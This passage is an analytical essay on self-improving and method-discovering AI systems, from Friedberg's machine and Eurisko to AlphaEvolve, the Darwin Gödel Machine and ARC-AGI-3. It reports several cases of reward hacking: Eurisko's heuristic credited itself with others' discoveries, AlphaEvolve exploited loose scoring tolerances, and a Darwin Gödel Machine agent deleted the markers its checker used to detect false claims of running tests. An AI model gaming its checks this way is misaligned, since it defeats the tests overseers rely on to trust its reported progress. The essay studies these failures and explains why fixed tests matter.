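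Dietterich showed that a program without outside input can't learn at the knowledge level, because with unlimited time it would already have worked out everything that follows from what it contains. Whether a program learns at this level also depends on how much of it one counts as the system. LEX, a program for solving calculus problems, learns which technique to try first. As a whole it only gets faster, since it could eventually have solved the same problems by trying everything. But the part that recommends techniques does learn at the knowledge level, because it started with no recommendations.

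This division differs from the one between old and new methods. A program that solves Turing's number puzzle by testing only perfect squares has a new method, but under Dietterich's test the change would be a gain in efficiency, because both methods lead to 81. The stacking program's shortcut is a new method in the same sense. So a program can acquire methods without acquiring knowledge from outside, and Dietterich's theorem doesn't rule that out.

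### Friedberg's machine

R. M. Friedberg, a second-year medical student at Harvard, made one of the earliest attempts to have a program find its own methods. The Harvard Crimson reported in January 1958 that he had run his tests the previous summer on an IBM 704. He wanted a machine that could "do things without being told precisely how".

Friedberg simulated a very simple computer, called Herman, and a short program of elementary instructions for it. A "teacher" gave Herman a problem and checked the result, and a "learner" changed the program. According to the abstract of Friedberg's *A Learning Machine* (1958), the procedure tried many programs and chose, for each position, the instruction most often associated with success. The problems were tiny, such as copying one bit from one place to another.

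Friedberg claimed only "limited success" in his abstract, though the Crimson wrote that the computer had learned from experience. *Some experiments in machine learning* (1959) reports several hundred thousand errors before the first successful trial, on one of the simplest tasks Friedberg could think of. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, later wrote that the machine had taken about a thousand times longer than pure chance would. In a more favourable follow-up, also called *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) compared the machine with versions that did not score individual instructions and found that scoring could help.

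An individual instruction is hard to score because it is seldom useful by itself. If a task needs four correct instructions, a program with three of them may fail just as badly as one with none. Decision-tree learning has the same problem with parity, where a single input usually doesn't help predict the output.

The number of trials needed rises steeply as tasks grow. If one task takes 300,000 trials, a task made of two such parts takes about 90 billion, because the program has to get both parts right at once. If it could solve one part, keep it and then solve the other, it would need only 600,000. In his later paper, Friedberg therefore looked at ways to divide a problem into parts.

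### AM

Douglas Lenat's AM, completed at Stanford in 1976, searched for interesting mathematics. It started with about a hundred concepts from elementary set theory and about 250 heuristics, rules of thumb for deciding what to try next. Each concept was a record with slots for its definition, examples, generalisations and estimated worth. AM kept a list of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and scored each one based on the reasons for doing it. It took the highest-scoring task, applied the relevant heuristics, and added any new concepts and tasks they produced.

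For example, one of AM's heuristics was to loosen a definition if hardly anything satisfied it. When AM tested pairs of lists for equality, few passed. It defined two lists as equal, roughly, if their first items were equal and the rest of the lists were equal. AM deleted the condition about first items, which left a definition that any two lists of the same length satisfy. It then replaced every item in a list with the same symbol, so that all lists of three items became identical and in effect represented the number three. AM reached addition and multiplication from operations on these lists.

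Another heuristic was to look at the inputs for which an operation gives extreme results. AM applied this to the operation that lists a number's divisors. Only the number 1 has a single divisor. The numbers with exactly two are the primes, and those with three, such as 4, 9 and 25, are the squares of primes. The last pattern gave AM a reason to rate the primes more highly. AM, which had no means of proving anything, later conjectured that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as Christian Goldbach had suggested in 1742.

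After AM had developed a few hundred concepts, it produced little of value. Lenat's original explanation was that it had moved from set theory to number theory, while its heuristics had not changed. They worked well for sets and to some extent for numbers, but AM needed heuristics specific to number theory to make progress there, and it could not create them.

Lenat and John Seely Brown offered a deeper explanation in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984). Part of AM's apparent skill came from Lisp, the language in which it stored its definitions as short programs. Mathematicians and computer scientists had designed Lisp to express such ideas compactly, so a small random change to a short definition often produced another meaningful concept, as it did with equality. As AM went on, its definitions grew longer, and small changes to a long program usually produce nonsense.

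Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna raised a different problem in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984). They found that Lenat's published accounts did not agree with one another or with what he had disclosed of the program. His general description suggested a simple, uniform procedure, but the program depended on many special routines. Some heuristics were too vague for another researcher to reproduce. The step from lists to numbers relied on a rule for converting items to a standard form, and that rule looked as if someone had written it with the discovery in mind.

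Ritchie and Hanna's criticism bears on where AM's methods came from. If Lenat used his knowledge of mathematics to choose rules that would lead to known results, the discoveries were partly his. Ritchie and Hanna did not show that AM had printed out stored results, and it clearly combined its rules in sequences that Lenat had not written down. But its rediscovery of primes is poor evidence of what it would have done in a field that Lenat did not know.

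### Eurisko

Lenat designed Eurisko to overcome AM's fixed heuristics. It stored each heuristic as a record with slots, the same form it used for mathematical concepts, so one heuristic could work on another. The rule "if a concept is sometimes useful, try a more specialised version" could apply to a set of numbers, to another heuristic or to itself. Eurisko tracked how well each heuristic performed and adjusted its worth. Lenat also split heuristics into many small slots so that changing one slot would often leave a sensible rule, just as small changes to AM's Lisp definitions had often left sensible definitions.

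Eurisko's best-known success was in the Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, in which players design fleets of spaceships under a budget and a long set of rules. Eurisko played simulated battles between fleets and revised both its designs and its rules for designing. One rule it developed was to choose values close to an extreme but not at it. Lenat won the American championship with Eurisko's fleet in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and he won again in 1982.

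Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the win and Eurisko about 40 per cent, and said that neither could have won alone. After every twelve hours or so of computing, he went through the program's results, deleted heuristics he thought wrong and rewarded those he liked. Showing what Eurisko could acquire by itself would have required a run without these interventions.

The power to edit heuristics also created a new kind of fault. One heuristic Eurisko produced quickly reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat and Brown found that it looked for valuable new results and added its own name to the list of heuristics credited with helping to discover them. Because Eurisko's rules could alter its code, they could also alter any safeguard written there. Lenat finally made a small part of the program unalterable by the rules.

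### DreamCoder

DreamCoder, a system that Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, widens its reach by repeatedly adding routines to its own programming language. People start it off with some basic operations and a set of tasks, each defined by examples of inputs and outputs.

1. It searches for a program that solves each task, and a neural network suggests which operations to try.
2. It compares the programs it has found, rewrites them to expose parts that they have in common, and adds a common part to its library if this makes the whole collection shorter.
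3. It trains the neural network on solved tasks and on problems that it generates by running random programs from the library.

For example, DreamCoder's basic list operations did not include sorting numbers. From easier tasks, it built a routine that keeps the items meeting some condition. It used this to build a routine that finds the largest item, then used that to build one that finds the item of any given rank, such as the third largest. The last routine makes sorting simple, because a program can go through the ranks in order and list the item at each one.

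DreamCoder's sorting program contains 32 function calls when written in the original operations. Ellis and colleagues estimated that a brute-force search for it would have taken more than 10⁷² years. The system found it in minutes using the learned library.

Fodor's premise holds for DreamCoder, since the starting language could already express the sorting program, but that was of no practical use until the library existed. Each new routine in the library also changes which programs DreamCoder tries early. This is because learning systems usually favour the simplest hypothesis that fits, and what counts as simple depends on the language, according to artint.info. For example, sorting a list may take a complicated program in one language and a short one in another.

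The sorting procedure is a new method by most of the tests that matter here. No one put it in the code or the input, it works on lists the system has never seen, and it stays in the library. However, people already knew the procedure, and they helped the system find it by including tasks of increasing difficulty. If DreamCoder can't solve any task in a set, it has no programs to compare and nothing to add to its library. In another experiment, Ellis and colleagues gave it only very basic Lisp operations and a few easy programming tasks. It rebuilt many of the standard routines of functional programming, but this took about five days on 64 processors.

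### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses large language models to suggest changes to a program. The user supplies the program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve builds a prompt from some of the earlier versions in its database and their scores. Google's Gemini models then propose changes, the scoring program runs the new version, and AlphaEvolve saves promising versions in the database for later prompts. This cycle may repeat thousands of times.

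AlphaEvolve's most discussed result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 matrices, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers.

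This is a method, since it applies to every pair of 4 × 4 matrices and, used repeatedly, to larger ones. It is a narrower advance than some reports suggested. Abraham Waksman had published a procedure in 1970 that needs only 46 multiplications, but it relies on *a* × *b* being equal to *b* × *a*, which holds for numbers but not generally for matrices. His procedure, unlike Strassen's, therefore doesn't work on blocks of a larger matrix.

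Other results were answers rather than methods. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement in which 593 spheres touch a central sphere of the same size in eleven dimensions, one more than the previous record. The result is a list of positions, not a procedure that could be applied in twelve dimensions. Across more than fifty mathematical problems, the system matched the best known result in about three-quarters of cases and beat it in about a fifth. Google also used it to improve a rule for assigning jobs to computers in its data centres, and said the change recovered 0.7 per cent of its computing capacity worldwide.

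In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (November 2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. In some runs they asked for programs that would work for a problem of any size, and scored them on several sizes. This sometimes produced general constructions that people could study and prove correct. They also found that AlphaEvolve was good at exploiting weaknesses in the scoring programs, such as a loose numerical tolerance, so they had to write the scoring code very carefully.

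A system from January 2026 also changes the language model. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues kept training an open-weight model by reinforcement learning while it worked on a single problem. One such problem, posed by Paul Erdős, is to find the lowest possible value of a certain overlap between two sets of numbers. The best human construction had given an upper limit of 0.380927. AlphaEvolve lowered this to 0.380924, and the new system lowered it to 0.380876. The improvement is small in absolute terms but much larger than AlphaEvolve's. The new result is also a single construction, although the model's weights changed during the search.

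### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Unlike AlphaEvolve, which improves programs that its users give it, the Darwin Gödel Machine improves its own code. Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues described it in May 2025. Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a "Gödel machine" in 2003 that would rewrite any part of its code once it had proved that the change would help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with tests.

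The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a harness. It picks an agent from its archive, shows it the record of a task it failed and prompts it to improve its harness. The agent then edits its own code. The system tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works. It is more likely to pick agents with good scores, but it can also pick weaker ones. Some improvements depend on earlier changes that brought no immediate benefit, and a system that kept only its best agent would lose those changes.

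The first agent solved 20 per cent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in public software. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same throughout. The changes to the agents included better tools for viewing and editing files, a record of earlier attempts, and a step that generates several solutions and picks the best. Performance rose less when the researchers stopped the agents from revising the code that makes revisions, or when they kept only the latest agent.

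SWE-bench Verified has since proved unreliable. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, out of the benchmark's 500. At least 59.4 per cent of the audited problems had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Leading models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

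These defects cast more doubt on the 50 per cent figure than on the rise from 20 per cent. The first and last agents used the same frozen model, so any memorised solutions were available to both, though a better harness may have made them easier to recall. The faulty tests found in the audit affect about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 per cent, too few to account for a gain of 30 points. Scores also rose on Polyglot, and the improved harness helped other language models, which are further reasons to think the gain was real.

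In a different experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tests. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking code used to detect such claims. Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic had exploited its scoring in much the same way more than forty years earlier.

Successors have changed how the system chooses and makes revisions. The Huxley–Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang and colleagues presented in October 2025, chooses which agents to revise by how well their descendants perform, because an agent's own score proved a poor predictor of its descendants' performance. In *Hyperagents* (March 2026), Zhang and colleagues made the instructions for producing revisions part of the code that an agent can revise. They tested the system on tasks other than programming, such as reviewing scientific papers and designing rewards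 for simulated robots. The system added a lasting memory and a way to track performance to its own code, and these also sped up its progress on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems.

### What stays fixed

Every one of these systems has parts that it can't change.

| System | What it can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Friedberg's machine | Herman's program | The possible instructions, the tasks, the scoring |
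| AM | Concepts and the list of tasks | The heuristics |
| Eurisko | Concepts and heuristics | A protected core of code |
| DreamCoder | The library and the neural network | The basic operations, the tasks, the three-step cycle |
| AlphaEvolve | The marked parts of a program | The language models, the scoring program |
| *Learning to Discover at Test Time* | Candidate solutions and the model's weights | The training algorithm, the scoring program |
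| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's harness | The language model, the tests, the choice of parents |
| *Hyperagents* | The harness and the way it makes revisions | The language model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |

A fixed outer loop does not in itself limit which methods a system can hold, for the same reason that a universal machine's fixed table does not limit which programs it can run. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine write ordinary code, which can express any computable method. But the loop does affect whether and how soon they find a particular method. Friedberg's machine could express any program that fitted in Herman's memory, yet it was still searching after hundreds of thousands of trials.

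The system keeps the candidates that score well. Scoring can reward a method that nobody has thought of, because checking a result is often much easier than finding a way to produce it. To score a procedure for multiplying matrices, a program needs only to check the product and count the multiplications. But such a system does not select for abilities that its tests don't measure. If a Darwin Gödel Machine agent had become good at making school timetables, the tests on faulty software would not have shown it.

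Letting a system change its own tests to escape this limit is risky, because the easiest way to improve a score is often to alter how the system calculates it. Lenat had to protect part of Eurisko's code for this reason. A test that the system cannot change limits what the system can gain, but it also gives people grounds for believing that the system has gained anything.

The language model matters because it proposes the changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements were new to its first agent, but engineers had already built coding agents that edit files precisely or choose among several solutions, and the model's training data probably described such techniques. In that experiment, the loop may have done little more than test which of the model's existing techniques worked.

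The matrix procedure is better evidence that a loop can go further. As far as anyone knows, no text described it, so the models can't have recalled it, and they would have been extremely unlikely to write it in one attempt. Suppose an improvement takes ten changes and the model proposes each one once in a hundred attempts. The chance of getting all ten at once is one in 10²⁰. If every change raises the score, the system can keep each one and move on to the next, and it needs only about a thousand attempts. The system loses this advantage when a change brings no benefit until others are in place, unless it happens to keep the change anyway.

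By Dietterich's test, AlphaEvolve learned nothing new about matrices. The models, the loop and the scoring program received no further outside input, and with unlimited time they could have found the same procedure by trying every possible one. Still, the system found a method that neither its makers nor, apparently, anyone else had known.

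## Do current models cope with tasks their makers did not foresee?

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine worked on tasks that people had chosen. Tasks that are new to both a model and its makers are harder for it to handle. François Chollet has designed a series of tests of how well models handle such tasks. In 2026 the best models went from almost complete failure on the latest test to nearly perfect scores, but people disagree about whether its tasks were still unforeseen by then.

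### Buying skill

Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a high score on a task reveals little about a system's intelligence, because developers can raise the score without making the system more intelligent.

Developers can build knowledge into a program. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Chollet thought that the developers of such programs solve the puzzles in general form themselves and write down the solution, so the program is no more intelligent than the paper a proof is written on.

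A model's makers can also improve its skill at a task by adding data. A program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good move. In a new situation, it would find the most similar stored one and copy the move. With enough entries it could play very well, but it would be no better at any other game. OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

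Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice on tasks they did not know in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

His definition also takes account of how far a task goes beyond the practice for it. He called this generalisation difficulty:

difficulty = H(full solution, given practice solution) / H(full solution)

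The practice solution is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the practice cases, and the full solution is the shortest one that does well enough on the real task. H is the number of bits needed to describe a program, either from scratch or starting from another program. Suppose the post office practises on parcels from Monday to Thursday, when "over 12 is late" works perfectly, but every parcel posted on a Friday is late. If the full solution takes 100 bits to describe from scratch and 40 bits starting from the practice solution, the difficulty is 40/100, or 0.4. If the practice solution already handles Fridays, the difficulty is zero. No general procedure can calculate these shortest descriptions, so the formula is more useful for thinking about tests than for scoring them.

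### New to the system or new to its developer

Chollet distinguished two kinds of generalisation. System-centric generalisation is a learning system's ability to handle situations it has not encountered. Developer-aware generalisation requires the situations to be new to the developer as well. For example, an engineer who knows about the Friday delays might build them into a learning program whose records stop on Thursday. If the program predicts its first Friday correctly, it shows only system-centric generalisation, because its developer already knew about the delays.

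Chollet held that a static program, one that a person has written and that does not learn, has no intelligence of its own. But he allowed that such a program can handle cases its author did not foresee. His definition of developer-aware generalisation covers systems that are "either learning or static", since hand-written rules for recognising images may also work on images their author never saw.

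He did not count success that was certain in advance as generalisation. A sorting program proved correct for every list does not generalise when it sorts a new one. By that standard, the satisfiability solver Glucose did not generalise when it worked on Pythagorean triples, although its makers had not planned for that task.

A language model with frozen weights is harder to classify in Chollet's formal scheme, where an intelligent system produces a "skill program" for each task. One of his examples of a skill program is the network produced by training on a game. But if a frozen language model works out an unfamiliar game and writes down how to play it, the model is also acting as the intelligent system, and its notes are part of the skill program it produces.

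### Games without instructions

In Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1 (2019), the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Larger training runs barely raised language models' scores, but in late 2024 models that reason at length before answering began to do well. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) uses the same format with harder rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, replaced the grid puzzles with games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

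The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player gets no explanation of what the keys do or what counts as winning. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and how to reply. The first level is easy enough to teach the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

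The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed from one another, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They published 25 games and kept 110 private, making the private ones harder and deliberately unlike the public ones.

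Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, it therefore means that each game can be solved by some people. OpenAI has estimated from the official records that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

The score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes:

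level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median number of actions taken by people who completed the level. If it is 10, a model that takes 20 actions scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Thinking does not count as an action. A model that uses fewer actions than the human figure gets a limited bonus.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A model that matches the human action count on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 per cent. If it takes twice as many actions on those levels, it scores 10 per cent.

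### From 0.5 to nearly 100 per cent

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37 per cent, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. At that time ARC Prize compared models with the second-best of ten human players. After it switched to the median player, the best score from the launch was 0.50 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6. A model could get that score by completing only the first level, at human speed, in about four of the 55 private games used to test commercial models.

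The next models did no better. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. Scores then rose quickly, as shown by the main results in *ARC-AGI-3* and in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and *Results*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5 |
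| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9 |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | Not stated | 97.5 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not stated | 97.7 |
| November | GPT-6.2 | Not stated | 100.0 |

According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so the model can reuse earlier work. The later scores are close to Astra's Provider Adapter score but can't be compared directly with its Standard score of 62.7 per cent.

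With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human figure on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understood a game's rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people even after they learned to finish the games.

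Action counts cover only part of what Chollet meant by efficiency. They measure how much experience a player needed within a game, but not how much it had beforehand. A leading model has trained on far more text than anyone could read, and perhaps on many games. Action counts also leave out the cost of thinking. Astra's run at maximum effort cost $17,332, or about $315 a game, while the human testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game finished.

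### The notation Astra invented

Astra began each game without knowing its rules and kept notes on what it found out. In a game labelled s5i5, which has coloured parts that extend and retract, it referred to each part by the number of its colour. The note "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)" recorded which grid cells operated which controls. Another note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", was a plan with three steps in a fixed order.

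ARC Prize called Astra's notes an algebraic shorthand, but not a full programming language. Other models had written similar notes, but Astra's were more precise and compact. Claude Opus 5 had already translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections in July.

The note about the controls contains facts, much as a bandit network's memory contains the record of each slot machine. The three-step plan is an answer for one position. Neither is a method by itself, though Astra could use the shorthand to make new plans as the game went on. Astra may have learned the general technique of describing a game in symbols during training.

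Astra came closer to writing a method in another experiment, where a harness called PRO-LONG let it write and run code. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra first wrote a program to find routes through the maze. It then added one for the combat rules and another for the patrols, and used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen.

Astra wrote these programs to fit rules it had discovered during play, and they could handle many positions. Astra's weights did not change. Programmers have long known how to search a maze, so the individual techniques were probably familiar to Astra, but nobody had given it a procedure for this combination of rules.

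### How much the harness contributes

The foundation did not originally want official scores to depend on a harness, the software surrounding a model, because a person's ideas in that software could make the model look more capable. In the foundation's early tests, researchers built harnesses around a few public games and then tried them on others. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0 to 97.1 per cent, but on another game the model scored 0 per cent with or without it. The foundation also released a harness that scores 100 per cent on every public game by replaying human moves.

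OpenAI objected that the official harness had lowered its models' scores. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explained that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could see brief notes about its recent moves but not the reasoning behind them, so it kept having to work out the game again.

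GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in its products. One retained the model's reasoning, and the other summarised old messages instead of deleting them. The model also produced about a sixth as much output as before. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted such settings if they were available to all users and not developed for the test, but ruled out harnesses that contained knowledge of the test's format.

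The Provider Adapter applies this distinction. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with it even when reasoning effort was set to "none", the lowest of its six scores. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the 99.9 per cent was the score of an assembled system, while OpenAI was selling a model. TNW also noted that many reports, including its own, had compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent on the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between 7.8 and 62.7 per cent.

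TNW is right about the comparison, but its objection doesn't show that the adapter supplied Astra's method. The adapter preserves what the model has worked out and contains no strategy for the games. In the formula for Turing's two kinds of rule, the weights and harness code belong to the permanent F, and the preserved reasoning is part of r. If r disappears after every move, the system has little chance to build on what it has learned.

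Other harnesses give the model more help. TNW reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built, although it had scored 30.2 per cent on the Standard harness. The Strands Agents team, which makes agent software, says that the same model scored 99.95 per cent with its harness. This harness gave the model a record of past moves and let it search files and write scripts. The score is the vendor's own claim, and letting a model run code gives it tools that the human testers did not have. But the tools were general, and the model still had to work out what to do with them.

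### Practice on similar puzzles

A model might also do well because its developer trained it on similar puzzles. The foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its first two tests. When the foundation checked Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the tests' standard colour code, in which 3 means green and 6 means magenta. The prompt did not name the test or explain the code, so the model had probably seen a good deal of ARC data in training.

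A developer can make many more practice puzzles than ARC has published by having a model invent and solve them, checking the answers with a program and training on the successful reasoning. After millions of these, a private test puzzle may be new in detail but similar to one the model has practised. The foundation can reject a harness built for the test, but it has no comparable way to remove such practice from a model.

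Opus 5's large gain on ARC-AGI-3 in July raised the suspicion that it had been trained on similar puzzles, because its developers finished it after the benchmark's format was public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares that gain with the model's results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less and was statistically tied with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this was consistent with training on the genre, though he could not tell what data Anthropic had used.

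Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that the conventional puzzle might not test novelty and that one bad result could be an exception. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite doing far worse overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, though by less than on ARC-AGI-3. The results are compatible with both a general improvement and extra practice on this kind of game.

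Smaller models' scores add to the doubt. In November, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Its ability to infer rules from grids evidently did not carry over to the games in ARC-AGI-3. The gap could be due to practice on the older puzzles, or to difficulty in exploring and keeping track of a long game.

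### How long a test stays unforeseen

Developers have known since March 2026 that ARC-AGI-3 uses coloured grids, a handful of controls and hidden goals, though each private game may be new. In 2019 Chollet criticised tests that used new levels of a known game because they measured only local generalisation, the ability to handle new cases of a familiar task. ARC-AGI-3 is more demanding because the rules differ from game to game. Still, a perfect score in November is weaker evidence of developer-aware generalisation than the same score would have been at launch.

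Models failed the test when it was new, but that result is also hard to interpret, because the harness may have caused some of the failure. GPT-5.6 Sol's results show that discarding a model's reasoning can greatly reduce its score. Running the March models with their reasoning preserved would help separate the effect of memory from that of later training.

OpenAI also cites an example from outside the test, in which Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, showed GPT-5.6 Sol beating a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model could not have read about the finished game, but it could have learned a great deal from the first Slay the Spire.

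ARC Prize considers Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence. It notes that its own games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The results show that a model with frozen weights can work out the rules of a game it has not seen and play it well, but not how the same model would do on an entirely unfamiliar kind of test.

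### Open problems in mathematics

Open problems in mathematics avoid one weakness of the games, because developers can't train a model on a solution that nobody has found. A new proof may still rely on old methods, however.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model helped solve long-standing open problems and scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4. The FrontierMath score is a different kind of evidence from the open problems, because the mathematicians who set the FrontierMath questions already had the answers.

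OpenAI also credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. The conjecture applies to any network of points and lines in which removing a single line never cuts a connected part in two. It holds that every such network has a collection of closed loops that together use each line exactly twice. On a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces do this, because each edge belongs to two faces. OpenAI mentions the result only in passing, in its post about harness settings, and doesn't describe the proof there or name anyone who checked it. The claim alone therefore doesn't show whether the method was new.

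A smaller result from January 2026 is easier to assess. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system made by Harmonic, produced a proof for problem 728 in a public collection of questions that Paul Erdős posed. The problem is to determine when one product of factorials divides another. (The factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1.) Aristotle wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

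The proof relies on a theorem that Ernst Kummer published in 1852. If one adds *m* to itself in binary, the number of carries equals the number of times 2 divides the number of ways to choose *m* things from 2*m*. For *m* = 3, the sum is 11 + 11 = 110, with two carries. There are 20 ways to choose three things from six, and 20 is divisible by 2 twice. The same works for any other prime if one writes *m* in that base. The new proof shows that some numbers produce enough carries in many bases at once.

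The Lean proof established a new result, but its main techniques were already known. Nat Sothanaphan, who translated the proof into ordinary mathematics, noted that its overall strategy resembled earlier work by Erdős and Carl Pomerance. Terence Tao considered the problem solved more or less autonomously, after some feedback on a first attempt, but noted that similar methods had already proved similar results.

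Lean could confirm that the proof was correct, but not that it answered the question Erdős had intended. His wording was unclear, so people had to agree on the most sensible reading.

People also have to check that a problem is still open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the collection, replied that the model had found published solutions he had not known about. This was useful, but neither the methods nor the answers were new.

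One new proof is limited evidence that a model has found a new method. The evidence would be stronger if mathematicians used a technique from a model's proof on other problems, as they have with Kummer's theorem.
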